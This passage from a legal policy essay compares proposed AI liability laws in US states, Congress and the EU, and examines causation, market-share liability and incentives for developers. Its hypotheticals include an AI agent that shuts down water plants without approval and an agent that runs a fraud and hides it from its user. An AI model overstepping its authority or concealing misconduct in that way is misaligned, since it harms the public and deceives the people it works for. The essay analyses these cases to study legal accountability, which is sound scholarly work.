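The defendant would have two defenses. The first is that the model met the standard of care for people who do the same job. This would matter mostly for intentional torts and crimes, since the victim in a negligence case has already had to show that the model fell below that standard. The second is that the model merely performed worse than its user expected, in a way that would not be wrongful if a person had done it. This defense would cover a medical model that missed a tumor any careful doctor would also have missed.

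The water families would have a good claim because they weren't using the agent, and a person who wrecked the control software would have committed a crime. But the bill also requires that neither the user nor any company that modified the model intended the conduct or could reasonably have anticipated it. The developer would argue that a sensible utility would have anticipated trouble from an agent with unsupervised access to its pumps. If the jury agreed, the families would lose their strict liability claim against the developer, even if the developer was also partly to blame.

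The same requirement excludes most deliberate misuse. If a terrorist asks a model to help with a pathogen and it does, the user intended what the model did. A8833 would therefore not cover the Future of Life Institute's main example, a bioweapon. The ARCH Act would exclude most of the accidents that A8833 covers.

Because the bill protects only non-users, it would also treat members of the same family differently in cases like Soelberg. Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her, was not a user, so her estate could at least try to bring a claim, but her son's estate could not.

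A8833 would impose strict liability for near misses, as Weil proposes. The food factory could collect its $50 million without proving that the developer was careless. But like the ARCH Act, the bill adds no punitive damages, so the factory's award would not reflect the risk of a national blackout.

### Two bills in Rhode Island

The Rhode Island General Assembly's *H 5224* (2025) contains nearly the same rule. It also covers companies that fine-tune a covered model (train it further on new data) if they use at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spend more than $10 million, and it applies to copies of a model that someone has combined with other software, such as the water agent. Senator Victoria Gu, who sponsored a version in the state senate, said it was about AI that does something harmful its user never intended, as What's Up Newp (2025) reported.

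Its successor, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *H 8052* (2026), is much broader. It drops the computing threshold, so anyone who trains or fine-tunes any AI system counts as a developer, including a small clinic that adapts a free model to its own records. It also covers harm to users, so it would reach suicides by chatbot users. A developer would no longer escape liability merely because the user could have anticipated the harm. The user, or a company that had modified the system, would have to have caused the harm negligently or intentionally.

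Gilrein (2026), testifying for the technology trade group TechNet, called the bill's strict liability "unprecedented and inappropriate for AI development" and argued that the law normally reserves it for inherently dangerous activities. That objection is stronger against H 8052 than against the ARCH Act, because most of the systems H 8052 covers could not cause a disaster.

Gilrein's side would also gain something from H 8052, which makes New York's two defenses absolute and extends them to claims under common law and existing statutes. If a model met the standard of a careful human worker, its developer would be protected even against a claim that it negligently released the model, so victims, whom the bill is meant to help, would lose a claim they have today.

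### Vermont's bill keeps negligence

The Vermont General Assembly's *H.792* (2026) would not create strict liability, though it is sometimes grouped with these bills. Victims would have to prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care over the design, the warnings or an explicit promise about the product's safety. For a design claim, they would also have to show that the developer knew or should have known of the danger and that a practical alternative design existed. If a developer tested its system, disclosed the risks and kept the required records, its product would be presumed sound unless the victim proved otherwise.

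One clause appears to contain a mistake. Read literally, it requires the victim to prove that the developer accounted for foreseeable unintended uses, but the drafters presumably meant to require proof that the developer failed to do so.

H.792 would still help some people. It would cover any system used to run critical infrastructure, whatever its size, so the families would not have to argue about whether the water agent was a product. It also counts financial injury as harm, which might let the restaurant owner recover his lost business. The bill leaves existing claims in place, so victims could bring whichever claim was easier to prove.

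### Treating AI as a product

The Future of Life Institute has written a second template, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, for states that would rather extend products liability than declare AI abnormally dangerous. It would declare that a frontier model is a product, even if customers only use it over the internet, and that its outputs are part of it, which would settle the question that *Garcia* left open. The developer would be the manufacturer unless it proved that someone else had altered the model in an unforeseeable way, beyond routine fine-tuning, and that the alteration caused the harm.

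This bill has no minimum amount of harm, so it would apply to the flooded factory and to individual deaths. Victims would have to prove a defect, and the bill lists factors courts should consider. One is whether a person could realistically have stopped the model in time. The water agent acted at night without anyone's approval. If the only safeguard was a shutdown button that nobody was awake to press, the court could not treat that button as proof of a safe design. Other factors include the developer's security measures and how independent its testers were.

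The developer would have to keep test results, logs and incident reports for six years. If it could not produce them, the court could infer that they would have hurt its case. This partly answers Ramakrishnan's worry that liability discourages companies from investigating their own models, because a missing test could hurt a company in court as much as a bad result.

Resellers and deployers would be jointly and severally liable if they helped cause the harm. The utility in the water case would therefore be a defendant under this bill but exempt under the ARCH Act, and a state could pass both.

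The main federal proposal also uses products liability. Under the AI LEAD Act (S. 2937), developers of AI systems of any size could face claims over defective designs, inadequate warnings, broken promises and unreasonably dangerous products. Leake & Andersson explain that a developer would be strictly liable for an unreasonably dangerous product even if it had taken "all possible care". A jury could also infer a design defect from an accident of a kind that ordinarily results from one. This resembles the malfunction doctrine that Ramakrishnan would borrow for negligence.

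Under the bill, a deployer may have to pay if the developer is insolvent or beyond the reach of American courts. The deployer could get the suit against it dismissed if the developer was available and solvent, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*. This would give deployers a good reason to avoid financially weak or foreign developers. In the $60 billion water disaster, though, liability would pass from a developer that couldn't pay to a public utility that couldn't either. The bill would also apply to harm that happened before it passed, as long as the victim sued afterward, and developers would probably challenge that as unfair.

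Two other proposals in Congress concern AI agents. Senators Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act in October 2026. It would make a developer liable for hacking by its agents if the developer knew or should have known that they could hack and failed to take reasonable precautions (MeriTalk, *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*). This is a form of negligence, and the bill adds criminal penalties. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

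### Europe

The European Parliament proposed strict liability in October 2020, before any of the American bills. Its draft would have applied to operators of AI systems with uses listed as high-risk. An operator could be the business that used the system or the company that kept it running and controlled its features, so a frontier developer hosting its own model might have qualified. Operators could not have avoided liability by showing that they had been careful or that the system had acted on its own, and they would have had to carry insurance.

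The Parliament would also have capped an operator's liability at €2 million for all the deaths and injuries from one operation of a system, and at €1 million for property damage and some financial losses. The thirty families would have received less than €67,000 each, because the thousands of people who fell ill would have shared the same €2 million. A cap that small makes insurance easy to buy but gives the operator little reason to worry about a large disaster.

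The Parliament relies on the European Commission to propose laws, and the Commission did not take up strict liability for operators. In September 2022 it instead proposed the AI Liability Directive, which kept negligence as the standard. The directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused what its system did. The member states and the Parliament never agreed on the proposal. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw it and did so later that year.

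The European Union did adopt the revised Product Liability Directive, in October 2024. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. It explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product, except for free and open-source software that isn't supplied commercially. Victims must prove a defect, but courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. Courts can also presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that a defect is likely. National governments can no longer cap a manufacturer's total liability, which the 1985 directive allowed.

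If the water disaster happened in Germany, the thirty families could sue the software firm as the manufacturer of the agent and the model's developer as the maker of a defective component. The restaurant owner and the food factory could not use the directive, because it compensates only people and excludes property used solely for business. Developers would have a defense if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless the country had opted out of that rule. This defense could defeat a claim over a model that passed every available test and then failed, a case in which a negligence claim would also fail.

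### The measures compared

The "proof" column leaves out causation, which every victim would have to prove in some form.

| Measure | Who is liable | Harm covered | Proof required | Cap on compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARCH Act (model bill) | Frontier developers | Harm above one of four thresholds | That the harm reached a threshold | None |
| New York A8833 | First trainer of a model above 10^26 operations and $100 million | Any injury to a non-user, except defamation | Conduct that would be wrongful in a person and that the user could not have anticipated | None |
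| Rhode Island H 5224 | As in New York, plus large-scale fine-tuners | As in New York | As in New York | None |
| Rhode Island H 8052 | Anyone who trains or fine-tunes an AI system | Any injury, except defamation | Wrongful conduct that the user neither intended nor negligently caused | None |
| Vermont H.792 | Developers and some deployers | Physical, financial, emotional and reputational harm | Lack of reasonable care | None |
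| Frontier AI Product Liability Act (model bill) | Developers, distributors and deployers of frontier models | Harm covered by state products liability law | A defect | None |
| AI LEAD Act | Developers, and deployers in some cases | Harm from a defective AI system | A defect, which a jury may infer from the accident | None |
| European Parliament draft, 2020 | Operators of high-risk systems | Death, injury, property damage, some financial loss | Only that the system caused the harm | €2 million for death and injury, €1 million for other losses |
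| Revised Product Liability Directive | Manufacturers, including software and component makers | Death, injury, damage to personal property and data | A defect, which courts may presume | None |

None of the American measures would let courts award punitive damages without the usual proof of malice or recklessness.

### Where the bills stand

The ARCH Act and the product liability template have no legal force until a legislature passes them. Most states had finished their 2026 sessions when the institute published the ARCH Act, so the first real opportunity to introduce it there is January 2027.

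The other state bills have stalled. New York's A8833 went back to the Assembly's science and technology committee on 7 January 2026, the last action listed in BillTrack50's *NY A08833*. It will lapse when the legislature's two-year term ends in December. Vermont's H.792 never left the commerce committee and lapsed when the legislature ended its two-year session on 29 May (Bradley, 2026, *Vermont legislature adjourns biennium after passing compromise education reform bill*). In Rhode Island, House committees held both H 5224 and H 8052 for further study, the latter on 26 March 2026, according to BillTrack50. Gu's 2025 senate version died that June.

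The AI LEAD Act is still in committee and, like every other pending federal bill, will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress, where Democrats will control both chambers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts their majorities at at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, well short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto. President Trump has repeatedly rejected new AI regulation.

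Unlike the strict liability bills, Illinois's SB 3444, which OpenAI supports, would protect developers from liability for some large disasters if they met certain conditions.

### Could Washington override the states?

For two years, the technology industry has asked Congress to preempt state AI laws, meaning to override them with federal law. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Republicans tried again that November (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*).

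President Trump then acted without Congress, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and withheld some federal broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered onerous. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the order depends on the task force winning in court, but it has already had some effect. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one in May 2026, before any judge had ruled on the suits that the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI had brought against the original (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

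The leading bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced on 23 July 2026. An early draft would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The bill as introduced would stop states from imposing new "substantive obligations" on AI developers regarding risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, but would not override generally applicable law.

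Ordinary negligence and products liability are generally applicable, so the current suits against OpenAI would be safe. The ARCH Act is more exposed because it applies only to frontier developers. Its supporters could answer that it makes companies pay for harm but doesn't require them to disclose, audit or report anything. The product liability template would be harder to defend, since it requires developers to keep test results and incident reports and lets courts penalize those that don't.

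Developers could also argue that the prospect of paying damages is itself an obligation. The Supreme Court accepted a version of that argument in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), holding that federal approval of a medical device blocked most state suits over the device's safety. But in *Silkwood*, it held that federal regulation of nuclear plants did not prevent punitive damages. The outcome usually depends on what Congress wrote, so the clearest protection for the liability bills would be a sentence in the FRONTIER Act explicitly preserving them.

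On 19 November Trahan released an outline of a new version that would override only weaker state laws. Obernolte has not yet signed on to the changes, according to Lau and colleagues, who cite Politico. Trahan had not released the full text by the end of November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Strict liability for catastrophes would probably count as stronger than anything in her bill, but someone would have to decide which state laws qualify.

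Other proposals would restrict the states more. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reported that in October Anthropic offered members of Congress a draft bill that would override certain state laws, including some in California. Under a Senate draft described in Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*, developers would face negligence, strict liability and warranty claims under federal law, and in return Congress would displace the states' own AI rules. Under such a law, victims in every state would gain a claim at once, but a state that wanted to add something like Weil's punitive damages might no longer be able to.

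## Could victims prove that an AI model caused the harm?

Under all of the strict liability bills, victims would still have to prove that an AI model caused their harm. The thirty families in the water case could probably prove it, because the agent itself shut down the plants and the developer's servers produced its commands. Causation would be much harder to prove if people had done the damage with a model's help. Suppose a gang of hackers broke into the same utility and shut down the same two plants, and police later found the gang had used AI to prepare the attack.

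The gang's victims would have to show several separate things to win against a developer, and strict liability would spare them only one.

| What the victims must show | In negligence | Under strict liability |
|---|---|---|
| The attack would have failed without the model | Yes | Yes |
| The attack would have failed if the developer had taken reasonable care | Yes | No |
| The model came from the company they are suing | Yes | Yes |
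| The gang's crime does not relieve the developer of responsibility | Yes | Yes |
| The harm came from the right kind of risk | Yes, the risk that made the conduct careless | Yes, the risk that makes the activity abnormally dangerous |

### What the gang could have done without the model

A but-for cause doesn't have to be the main cause. The gang may have needed a stolen password, a flaw in the pump software and a program to exploit the flaw. If a model supplied only the program, it was still a but-for cause of the attack, unless the gang could have got the program some other way. In a state with joint and several liability, the developer could then owe the victims their full damages.

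The developer would answer that the gang could have written the program itself or bought one. Even a complete record of the model's answers to the gang might not settle this, because the dispute is about what would have happened without the model. The suicide cases raise the same difficulty. Ramakrishnan notes that OpenAI alleged in its answer in *Raine* that the teenager had a mental illness before he used ChatGPT. A jury couldn't be certain from his conversations whether he would have died anyway.

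The developer could also argue that the gang would have used a rival's model instead. If that defense always worked, no developer would be liable for an attack that several models could have assisted. Minnesota's supreme court faced a similar problem in *Anderson v. Minneapolis, St. Paul & Sault Ste. Marie Railway* (1920). It approved holding a railroad liable if its fire had merged with another and the two burned the plaintiff's land, even if the other fire alone would have done so. A court could treat two models the same way if each had written the gang a working program. The comparison is weaker if the gang used one model and could have used another, since the second played no part in the attack. The victims' best reply would be evidence that the rival's model would not have helped, such as records of it refusing similar requests.

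### Proving that the carelessness mattered

A negligence plaintiff must prove that the careless part of the defendant's conduct caused the harm, a requirement scholars call tortious-aspect causation. *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998) illustrates this extra burden. A naval hospital mistakenly told Patricia Zuchowicz to take twice the maximum recommended dose of a hormone drug, and she developed a fatal lung disease. The government admitted that the overdose was careless, but her husband still had to prove that the overdose caused the disease, because the drug might have caused it even at a normal dose.

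If the developer in the hacking case skipped a round of security tests, the victims would have to show both that the tests would have revealed the danger and that the developer would then have fixed the model or held it back.

In *The case for AI liability*, Weil (2025) gives an example in which victims may be unable to prove that an AI model caused the harm. A user tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent decides that the easiest way is to send fraudulent emails and steal identities, and it hides this so well that a careful user would not notice. The victims would have to name a specific precaution that the developer failed to take and prove that it would have prevented the theft. Weil helped design Rhode Island's 2025 Senate bill, which would remove that requirement.

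According to Ramakrishnan, Weil thinks the opacity of AI models makes the problem worse. Nobody can trace the harmful output back through the model's inner workings to the missing test, so the victims may be unable to connect the two. Weil concludes that developers should face strict liability, under which the victims would not have to show that connection.

Ramakrishnan replies that courts have often relaxed the proof they require when the ordinary rule would defeat a whole class of deserving plaintiffs. Under the heeding presumption, for example, many courts presume that a person injured by a product with no warning label would have read and obeyed one, because she can rarely prove it. In *Zuchowicz*, Judge Guido Calabresi ruled for the husband, reasoning that if an act is careless because it makes a particular kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident then happens, a court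 may infer that the carelessness caused it.

Courts have sometimes gone further and made the defendant disprove causation. In *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), a father and his young son drowned in a California motel pool, and nobody saw it happen. The pool had no lifeguard, and the motel had not posted the warning sign that state law required in that case. The state's supreme court made the motel prove that its violation had not caused the deaths, partly because a lifeguard would have been a witness.

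These cases would help the gang's victims if the developer had skipped a test for exactly what went wrong. A developer that never checked whether its model would write programs to attack industrial pumps is much like the naval hospital. The inference is weaker if the only fault was a generally hurried release, because Calabresi's reasoning depends on a link between the carelessness and a particular kind of accident. That reasoning also requires proof of carelessness, so it would not help people harmed by a careful developer's model, who are the victims Weil is most worried about.

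Ramakrishnan also thinks strict liability could make causation harder for victims to prove. Judges tend to be lenient about causation when the evidence of carelessness is strong, and under strict liability that evidence is officially irrelevant. Judges might keep relying on it without saying so. Or they might examine causation more strictly and dismiss more cases, though he admits that this is speculative. Victims could reduce the risk by suing in negligence as well, which would keep the evidence of carelessness in the case.

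### When the model only improved the odds

Often nobody will be able to say whether a particular attacker would have failed without the model. Experts can at most estimate how much AI raises the chance of success. Courts have long handled such estimates in lawsuits over drugs and chemicals, and many ask whether exposure at least doubled the risk.

If 10 in every 1,000 people get a disease without exposure to a chemical and 20 in every 1,000 get it after exposure, the chemical accounts for 10 of the 20 cases. The probability that it caused any one of those 20 cases is 50 percent. The plaintiff has to show a probability above 50 percent, so exposure must more than double the risk. In general, if exposure multiplies the risk by R, the probability of causation is (R − 1) ÷ R. When *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* returned to a federal appeals court in 1995, the judges used this reasoning against two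 children with limb defects whose mothers had taken a drug for morning sickness. None of the children's epidemiologists claimed that the drug more than doubled the risk.

The best public estimate of R for AI comes from a randomized trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The trial took place in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025, with 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. Researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally screen requests. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of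 making a virus from its genetic sequence.

The trial found no significant difference in its main outcome. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). More people with AI succeeded at growing cells (68.8 percent against 55.3 percent), but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 percent, and so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect.

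After seeing how few participants had succeeded, Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A ratio of 1.4 gives a probability of causation of 0.4 ÷ 1.4, or 29 percent, so a victim would lose in court. At the top of the interval, the probability is 62 percent, and the victim would win. At the bottom, AI makes success less likely, so the probability is zero.

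A plaintiff's lawyer could mislead a jury by presenting the 85.5 percent chance that AI helps at all, from the trial's pooled model, as the chance that AI caused the attack. If the ratio is 1.4, the chance that AI caused any one attack is still 29 percent. An expert might also argue that an attack takes several steps and that the advantage multiplies, so that three steps would give 1.4 × 1.4 × 1.4, or about 2.7. The trial does not support this, because its pooled estimate for completing all three core tasks was only 1.32, and the people with AI completed them slightly less often than those without it.

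The trial measured success at laboratory tasks, not attacks. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, split the work into separate exercises, and used paid volunteers with no wish to hurt anyone. Hong and colleagues caution against using their results as a worst-case estimate, since both the models and people's skill in using them are changing. A defendant could object to any figure drawn from the trial, and a plaintiff could fairly say that it is out of date.

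Even with a perfect estimate, the doubling test would make the developer pay for too few attacks or too many. If the ratio for attacks were 1.4, then out of every 14 successful attacks, 10 would have succeeded anyway and four would be due to AI. Each victim could show only a 29 percent chance that AI caused the harm, so all of them would lose, and the developer would pay nothing for the four attacks its model made possible. If the ratio were 2.6, every victim would win, and the developer would pay for 26 attacks though its model caused only 16.

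A court could avoid both errors by awarding each victim 29 percent of the loss in the first case and 62 percent in the second. Many states do something similar in medical malpractice. A patient whose doctor's delay reduced the odds of survival can recover damages for the lost chance, even if those odds were never above 50 percent. But courts have rarely extended that rule beyond medicine.

The 29 percent is also only an average, and evidence about a particular attacker can raise or lower the probability in that case. If the gang's messages show that it had been stuck on the pump software for months until a model solved the problem in an afternoon, a jury could find causation regardless of the average. Such evidence usually comes from records of what people asked the model and how it replied.

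### Logs, and models that leave none

A developer that offers its model through an API runs it on its own servers and can log every request and response. Ramakrishnan points out that this gives victims evidence they would lack if the developer had released the weights. The logs could show who used the model, when, and whether it helped or refused. The families in the Tumbler Ridge suits can argue about what OpenAI knew because the company has records of the shooter's account.

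An attacker who downloads a model's weights can run it on his own computer, where the developer can't see what he does. Unless the police recover that computer with its files intact, the victims may be unable to prove which model he used. He may also have retrained the model, in which case its developer could say that someone else created the harmful ability. Ramakrishnan fears that this rewards developers for releasing a model's weights, which is the riskier way to release it.

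Victims may struggle to prove causation even when the developer hosts the model, because developers delete many logs after a set period and some business customers arrange for the developer to keep none. Victims therefore have to act quickly. In May 2025, a federal magistrate judge in the *New York Times* copyright suit ordered OpenAI to preserve chat records that it would otherwise have deleted. Developers also change their models often, and Corporate Compliance Insights notes that updates and retraining can make it harder to identify which system caused an injury.

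### Three models, one attack

Suppose the police establish that the gang used models from three developers and that one of the models wrote the program that shut down the plants, but cannot tell which one. Under the ordinary rule, the victims would lose against all three developers, because each one's model probably didn't write the program. California's supreme court faced a similar problem in *Summers v. Tice* (1948). Charles Summers was hunting quail with two other men when both fired in his direction and a shotgun pellet hit him in the eye. Both had been careless, but he couldn't prove whose gun the pellet came from. The court required each hunter to prove that he had not fired the shot, and since neither could, both were liable.

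The rule would work well against the three developers if they all had to account for their models. Suppose two of them host their models and produce logs showing that the models refused to help, while the third released its weights and has no records. The first two would escape liability, and the third would pay, even though its lack of records would normally have protected it.

But the victims might not meet the conditions of *Summers*. Both hunters had been careless, so in negligence the victims would have to prove that all three developers were careless too. Under strict liability, it would probably be enough that all three had carried on the dangerous activity. The shot also had to come from one of the two defendants, so the victims could not use the rule if the gang, which is not a defendant, might have written the program itself. If each model had done a different job and the attack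 had depended on all three, the victims would not need the rule, because each model would be a but-for cause.

The alternative is market-share liability, from *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Judith Sindell developed tumors as a young woman after her mother had taken DES, a synthetic hormone prescribed to prevent miscarriages. Around 200 companies had made the drug, and she could not find out whose pills her mother took. California's supreme court refused to apply *Summers* because the company responsible might not have been among those she sued. It held instead that if she sued the makers of a substantial share of the DES sold, each would pay according to its share of the market unless it proved that it could not have made the pills.

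Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, argues for extending this rule to AI because a few large companies dominate the industry and their systems work in similar ways. Some harm, for example from AI-assisted gene editing, may also take years to appear, as it did with DES. She adds that the rule could encourage companies to track what they distribute, but concedes that courts have been reluctant to use it outside the DES cases, partly because it requires interchangeable products.

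That condition is a serious obstacle in the hacking case. DES makers used the same formula, so a company that sold 30 percent of the pills had created roughly 30 percent of the risk. AI models differ in what they can do and what they refuse to do. If the three developers have 60, 30 and 10 percent of the market, the rule would charge the largest 60 percent of the damages, even if its model refuses almost every request to attack a utility and criminals mostly use the smallest company's model. In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), New York's highest court rejected market-share liability for handgun makers for a similar reason. The guns were not identical and the makers sold them in different ways, so a company's share of sales was a poor measure of the risk it had created.

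The rule suits harms that come from something all models share. If several developers had trained on the same faulty medical data and all their models gave the same dangerous advice, a patient who couldn't remember which chatbot she had asked would be in much the same position as Sindell.

A different problem arises when several companies worked on a single model. Weil said on AXRP that if one company trains a model, a second fine-tunes it and a third sells it, victims could potentially sue all three. But a court would have to decide which of them had done something abnormally dangerous, and the others would be liable only for negligence. Some states would also limit each company to its own share of the damages, whereas the ARCH Act would make developers of the same model jointly liable. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) proposes that courts draw a graph of the links among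 developers, fine-tuners, deployers, users and AI systems before dividing responsibility. The graph could help a jury follow a complicated case, but it would not show what would have happened if one of the companies had acted differently.

### When the user is a criminal

Even if the victims prove that the model made the attack possible, the developer will argue that the gang is to blame. The law requires proximate cause, meaning that the defendant's conduct must be connected closely enough to the harm for liability to be fair, and a deliberate crime by someone else sometimes breaks that connection. After terrorists bombed the World Trade Center in 1993, its owner sued the companies that made the fertilizer in the bomb. In *Port Authority v. Arcadian* (1999), a federal appeals court rejected the claim, partly because the terrorists had deliberately turned a useful product into a weapon.

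But courts are much less forgiving when the defendant's conduct was dangerous because a criminal might exploit it. Ramakrishnan cites *United States v. Stevens* (2008), in which the widow of Robert Stevens, a Florida photo editor, alleged that the mailed anthrax that killed him in 2001 came from a government laboratory with poor security. Florida's supreme court held that a laboratory handling such material has a duty to guard against its theft and misuse. The same reasoning would cover a developer that let criminals steal a model able to attack power grids. It would apply less clearly to a developer that sold access to a general-purpose model, which, like fertilizer, has many honest uses.

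A crime doesn't automatically end strict liability either. In *Yukon Equipment v. Fireman's Fund* (1978), thieves broke into an explosives storage site near Anchorage and blew it up to hide the theft, damaging buildings as far as two miles away. Alaska's supreme court held the companies responsible for the explosives strictly liable, because thieves destroying evidence is not extraordinary. The gang's victims could argue that hackers using a model that is good at hacking is no more extraordinary.

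Weil thinks Meta could plausibly be liable if terrorists used a modified version of one of its open models to build a bioweapon. He says it is not plausible to hold Meta liable for less direct harm. For example, Chinese companies might learn from the same model and catch up with American ones, pushing OpenAI to rush out a system that hurts someone. Instead of relying on liability for such harm, he suggests regulating open releases directly.

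### The mink and the blasting

Strict liability for blasting doesn't cover a cyclist whom the blaster hits on the way to the site, and it can also exclude harm from the blast itself. In *Foster v. Preston Mill* (1954), a logging company's blasting frightened the mother mink on a farm more than two miles away, and they killed their young. The blasting was a but-for cause of the farmer's loss, but Washington's supreme court refused to apply strict liability because frightening mink is not among the risks that make blasting abnormally dangerous, such as flying debris and vibrations that damage buildings. Weil accepts the same limit for AI in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, where strict liability covers harm that results from "the inherently dangerous nature of the activity".

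The outcome would therefore depend on how the judge described the danger of frontier AI. If the danger is that a model may act on goals nobody gave it, the original water disaster qualifies but the gang's attack doesn't, because the model did what the gang asked. The reverse is true if the danger is that a model gives criminals abilities they would otherwise lack. The plaintiffs in each case would want a description broad enough to include both.

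Negligence has a similar test, which asks whether the harm was a foreseeable result of the carelessness, and the answer again depends heavily on how broadly the court describes the harm. Lior argues that courts should describe it broadly when a model pursues goals its makers did not intend, because a narrow test would let developers escape liability by saying nobody expected that particular failure. The Institute for Law & AI's *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* would relax the foreseeability requirement for plaintiffs because models are opaque partly by choice, as developers often put accuracy and efficiency ahead of interpretability. That argument is strongest where a developer passed up a more transparent design that would have worked nearly as well, but victims would have to prove this.

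A legislature could settle much of this in advance by listing the harms that a strict liability statute covers, as the ARCH Act does with its four thresholds.

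## Would strict liability make developers more careful than negligence does?

Strict liability would help victims get compensation, but the reformers mainly want to prevent disasters, so their case also depends on strict liability making developers more careful.

### How careful, and how much

Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, compared the incentives the two rules create. He assumed that companies are risk-neutral, meaning they treat a 1 percent chance of losing $100 the same as a certain loss of $1, and that courts cost nothing to run. He judged each rule by what people gain from risky activities minus the costs of precautions and accidents.

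Shavell distinguishes a company's care level, which is how carefully it does something, from its activity level, which is how much of it the company does. He argues that strict liability and negligence both produce the right level of care. Suppose a software firm puts AI agents in charge of factory equipment, and spending $50,000 on safeguards at each factory reduces the expected harm to outsiders there from $400,000 to $100,000. A strictly liable firm buys the safeguards because they lower its total expected cost from $400,000 to $150,000. A firm liable only for negligence also buys them, because it then owes no damages and has spent only $50,000.

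Strict liability and negligence differ in how many factories the firm takes on. Suppose a factory values the service at $120,000 and pays that much, while serving it costs the firm $50,000 and creates $100,000 of expected harm to outsiders. The contract costs society $30,000 more than it is worth. A strictly liable firm turns it down because it would have to pay for the harm. Under negligence, a firm that takes reasonable care accepts the contract and makes $70,000, because outsiders bear the harm.

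Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, concludes that courts should stop exempting dangerous activities from strict liability just because they are common. His examples include hunting, construction and piping natural gas.

A frontier developer's activity level includes how many models it trains, how quickly it releases them, and how many pumps and factories those models run. A judge in the water case can ask whether the developer tested its model properly, but probably wouldn't ask whether it should have sold the model to fewer utilities. Courts also have trouble applying negligence to the choice between a safer and a riskier way of doing the same thing. *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks* gives the example of someone who drives an SUV when a compact car would endanger other people less. A developer faces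 a similar choice between an agent that acts on its own and a tool that suggests each step to an engineer.

### Harms that no known precaution would prevent

Weil goes further in a July 2026 manuscript that Ramakrishnan quotes. He argues that a negligence court asks which further precaution the defendant should have taken, and that it cannot identify one when a model does damage through emergent behavior, which nobody designed and current science cannot predict or prevent. On this view, a developer that took every known precaution would owe nothing, even if building the model was a terrible idea.

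Ramakrishnan replies that releasing the model can itself be careless. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), a case about a woman who died after taking a diet drug, Pennsylvania's supreme court held that a company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Lord Reid took a similar view in *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), an English case about a woman hit by a cricket ball outside the ground. He thought a club should not play at all where the game creates a substantial risk. The club won because balls were rarely hit out of its ground.

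Ramakrishnan doesn't think the economists' distinction between care and activity levels would protect a developer from negligence liability. A lawyer can describe a risky release as too much activity or as too little care, and he finds the second description more natural. Judges sometimes dismiss claims that a defendant should not have engaged in an activity at all, often because society accepts the risk, as it does with driving. He sees no such acceptance of AI systems that may turn dangerous in ways nobody can foresee. Under California's standard instructions, jurors consider what a reasonably careful person would have done, and the instructions don't mention activity levels. He thinks a developer that told jurors it had no way to prevent the behavior would invite punitive damages.

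He found no case in which an AI developer had tried that defense. In *Raine*, OpenAI instead said that it had tested its model thoroughly and the model had passed. This is weak evidence, because there have been few such suits and most concern chatbots and suicide, where a company can plausibly point to precautions.

Ramakrishnan is probably right that a jury could blame a developer for releasing a model it knew it could not control. But negligence covers only unreasonable releases. Suppose a model would bring society $2 billion in benefits and $500 million in expected harm that no known precaution could reduce. Releasing it would be reasonable, so the developer would owe nothing in negligence for that harm. Under strict liability it would expect to pay the $500 million, which would give it a reason to keep the model out of the most dangerous uses. The standard in *Lance* is also hard to apply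 to a general-purpose model, since a model that millions of people find useful is not too harmful for anyone to use.

Strict liability statutes can avoid the argument about emergent behavior. The Future of Life Institute's ARCH Act bars a developer from defending itself by showing that its model acted autonomously, unexpectedly or contrary to its design.

### Paying for research that nobody requires

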